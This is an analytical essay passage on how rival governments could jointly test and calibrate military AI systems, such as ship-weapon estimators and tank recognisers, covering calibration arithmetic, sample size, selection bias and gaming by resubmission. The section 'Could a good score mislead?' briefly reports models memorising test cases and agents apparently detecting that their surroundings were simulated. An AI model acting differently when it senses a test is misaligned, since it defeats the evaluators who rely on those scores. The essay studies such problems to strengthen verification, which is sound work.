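Even yes-or-no results can reveal a lot if B is allowed to run enough tests. B could submit 500 pictures of tanks under one kind of camouflage net and 500 under another, then compare the results to decide which net to buy. The agreement would therefore have to fix the mix of cases and limit the number of tests.

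Inspectors can also seal a container of plutonium and later check that nobody has opened it, but they have no comparable way to confirm that the model in the machine is the one A's commanders use.

### Correcting two systems with the same outcomes

Suppose governments A and B each have a system that estimates how likely a suspicious ship is to be carrying weapons. They collect 200 past alerts for ships that inspectors later searched, so both accept the outcomes. The inspectors found weapons on 100 of the ships. A's system gives every ship an 80% chance, and B's system gives every ship 30%.

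The true rate was 50%, so A's estimates were 30 points too high and B's 20 points too low. If both countries board ships only when their estimates exceed 60%, A would have boarded all 200 and B none. After correcting their estimates to 50%, neither would board without more evidence. Each government can calculate its own correction from the public outcomes without revealing its score.

A test needs enough cases to show that an estimate is wrong. With 200 ships searched, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 57%, which rules out both 80% and 30%. If inspectors had searched only ten ships and found weapons on five, the range would be roughly 19% to 81%, and neither government would have to admit an error. Rivals can therefore calibrate systems that identify vehicles or cargoes much better than systems that predict attacks, because there are far fewer attacks to test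 against.

The correction may differ at other readings. A's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and should be 1 to 1, so A could divide its odds by 4. B's 30% is odds of 3 to 7 and should also be 1 to 1, so B could multiply its odds by 7/3. If these factors held at every reading, A's 90% would become about 69% and B's 10% about 21%. The organisers would need alerts at several readings to check whether the factors hold.

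They must also avoid choosing only cases on which the systems disagree. Suppose A's system gives each of 1,000 ships an 80% chance of carrying weapons, and 800 of them are, so its estimates are right on average. B's system could still rate 200 of those ships at 30%, and only 100 of the 200 might have weapons. From a test of just those 200, A would wrongly conclude that it should lower all its 80% ratings. The ships that navies search should also be typical of the ships being rated. If navies searched only the most suspicious ships, the test would overstate how often the others carry weapons.

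Even after a sound correction, both systems would give each of the 200 ships a 50% chance of being guilty. They would agree, but neither could distinguish the 100 guilty ships from the 100 innocent ones. A joint test should therefore also measure how well each system separates the two groups.

### Could a good score mislead?

A state could tune its system to do well on the test. If the cases are public, the model may memorise them, as commercial models sometimes do when test questions are in their training data. A model may also detect that it is being tested. In the network's third exercise, the English records alone included at least seven instances in which agents seemed aware that their surroundings were simulated. Fresh cases drawn from real events would help with both problems. If a state tunes its model to handle those cases well, the model has improved, whatever the state's motives.

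A state could also keep submitting versions of its system until one passes by luck. If the pass mark is 90 on a 100-case test, a system that is right 85% of the time has about a one-in-ten chance of passing. With five such versions and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Each side should therefore name one version in advance and have every attempt counted.

A harder objection to answer is that the real military systems may be nothing like the ones tested. A public model's score does not show how the same model behaves after secret training, with secret sensors and a different alert threshold. Kahl points out that outsiders can hardly tell which military platforms use AI. The best reply is that each government can repeat the tests privately on its classified systems. That would help it find its own errors, but its rival would have to take this on trust.

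Models also change much faster than inspection equipment. Britain and Norway spent years on one device, while AI developers may replace a model within months. A score should therefore apply only to the version tested. Software can run each test quickly, and a bank of 1,200 unseen cases would be enough for three years of quarterly tests with 100 new cases each time.

Any exchange of detailed results carries a serious risk of exposing weaknesses. If B learns that A's system misses most tanks under a certain camouflage net, B will use that net. To reduce this risk, the two sides could use only commercial photographs and publish an overall score instead of individual errors. But even an overall score could embarrass a government whose system is much worse than it has claimed, just as inspections between the wars would have exposed Britain's weak forces. Such a government would probably prefer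 to test its system on the public cases in private.

Finally, a pass could give officials too much confidence. A system that recognises parked tanks in daylight may fail on missile launchers at night, and people check less carefully when they trust the software. A government could also cite its certificate and insist that its rival has 83 tanks because both sides approved the system that counted them. The two sides should agree beforehand that a pass does not prove the system right in a new case, so in the tank dispute they would still have to look at the eight objects.
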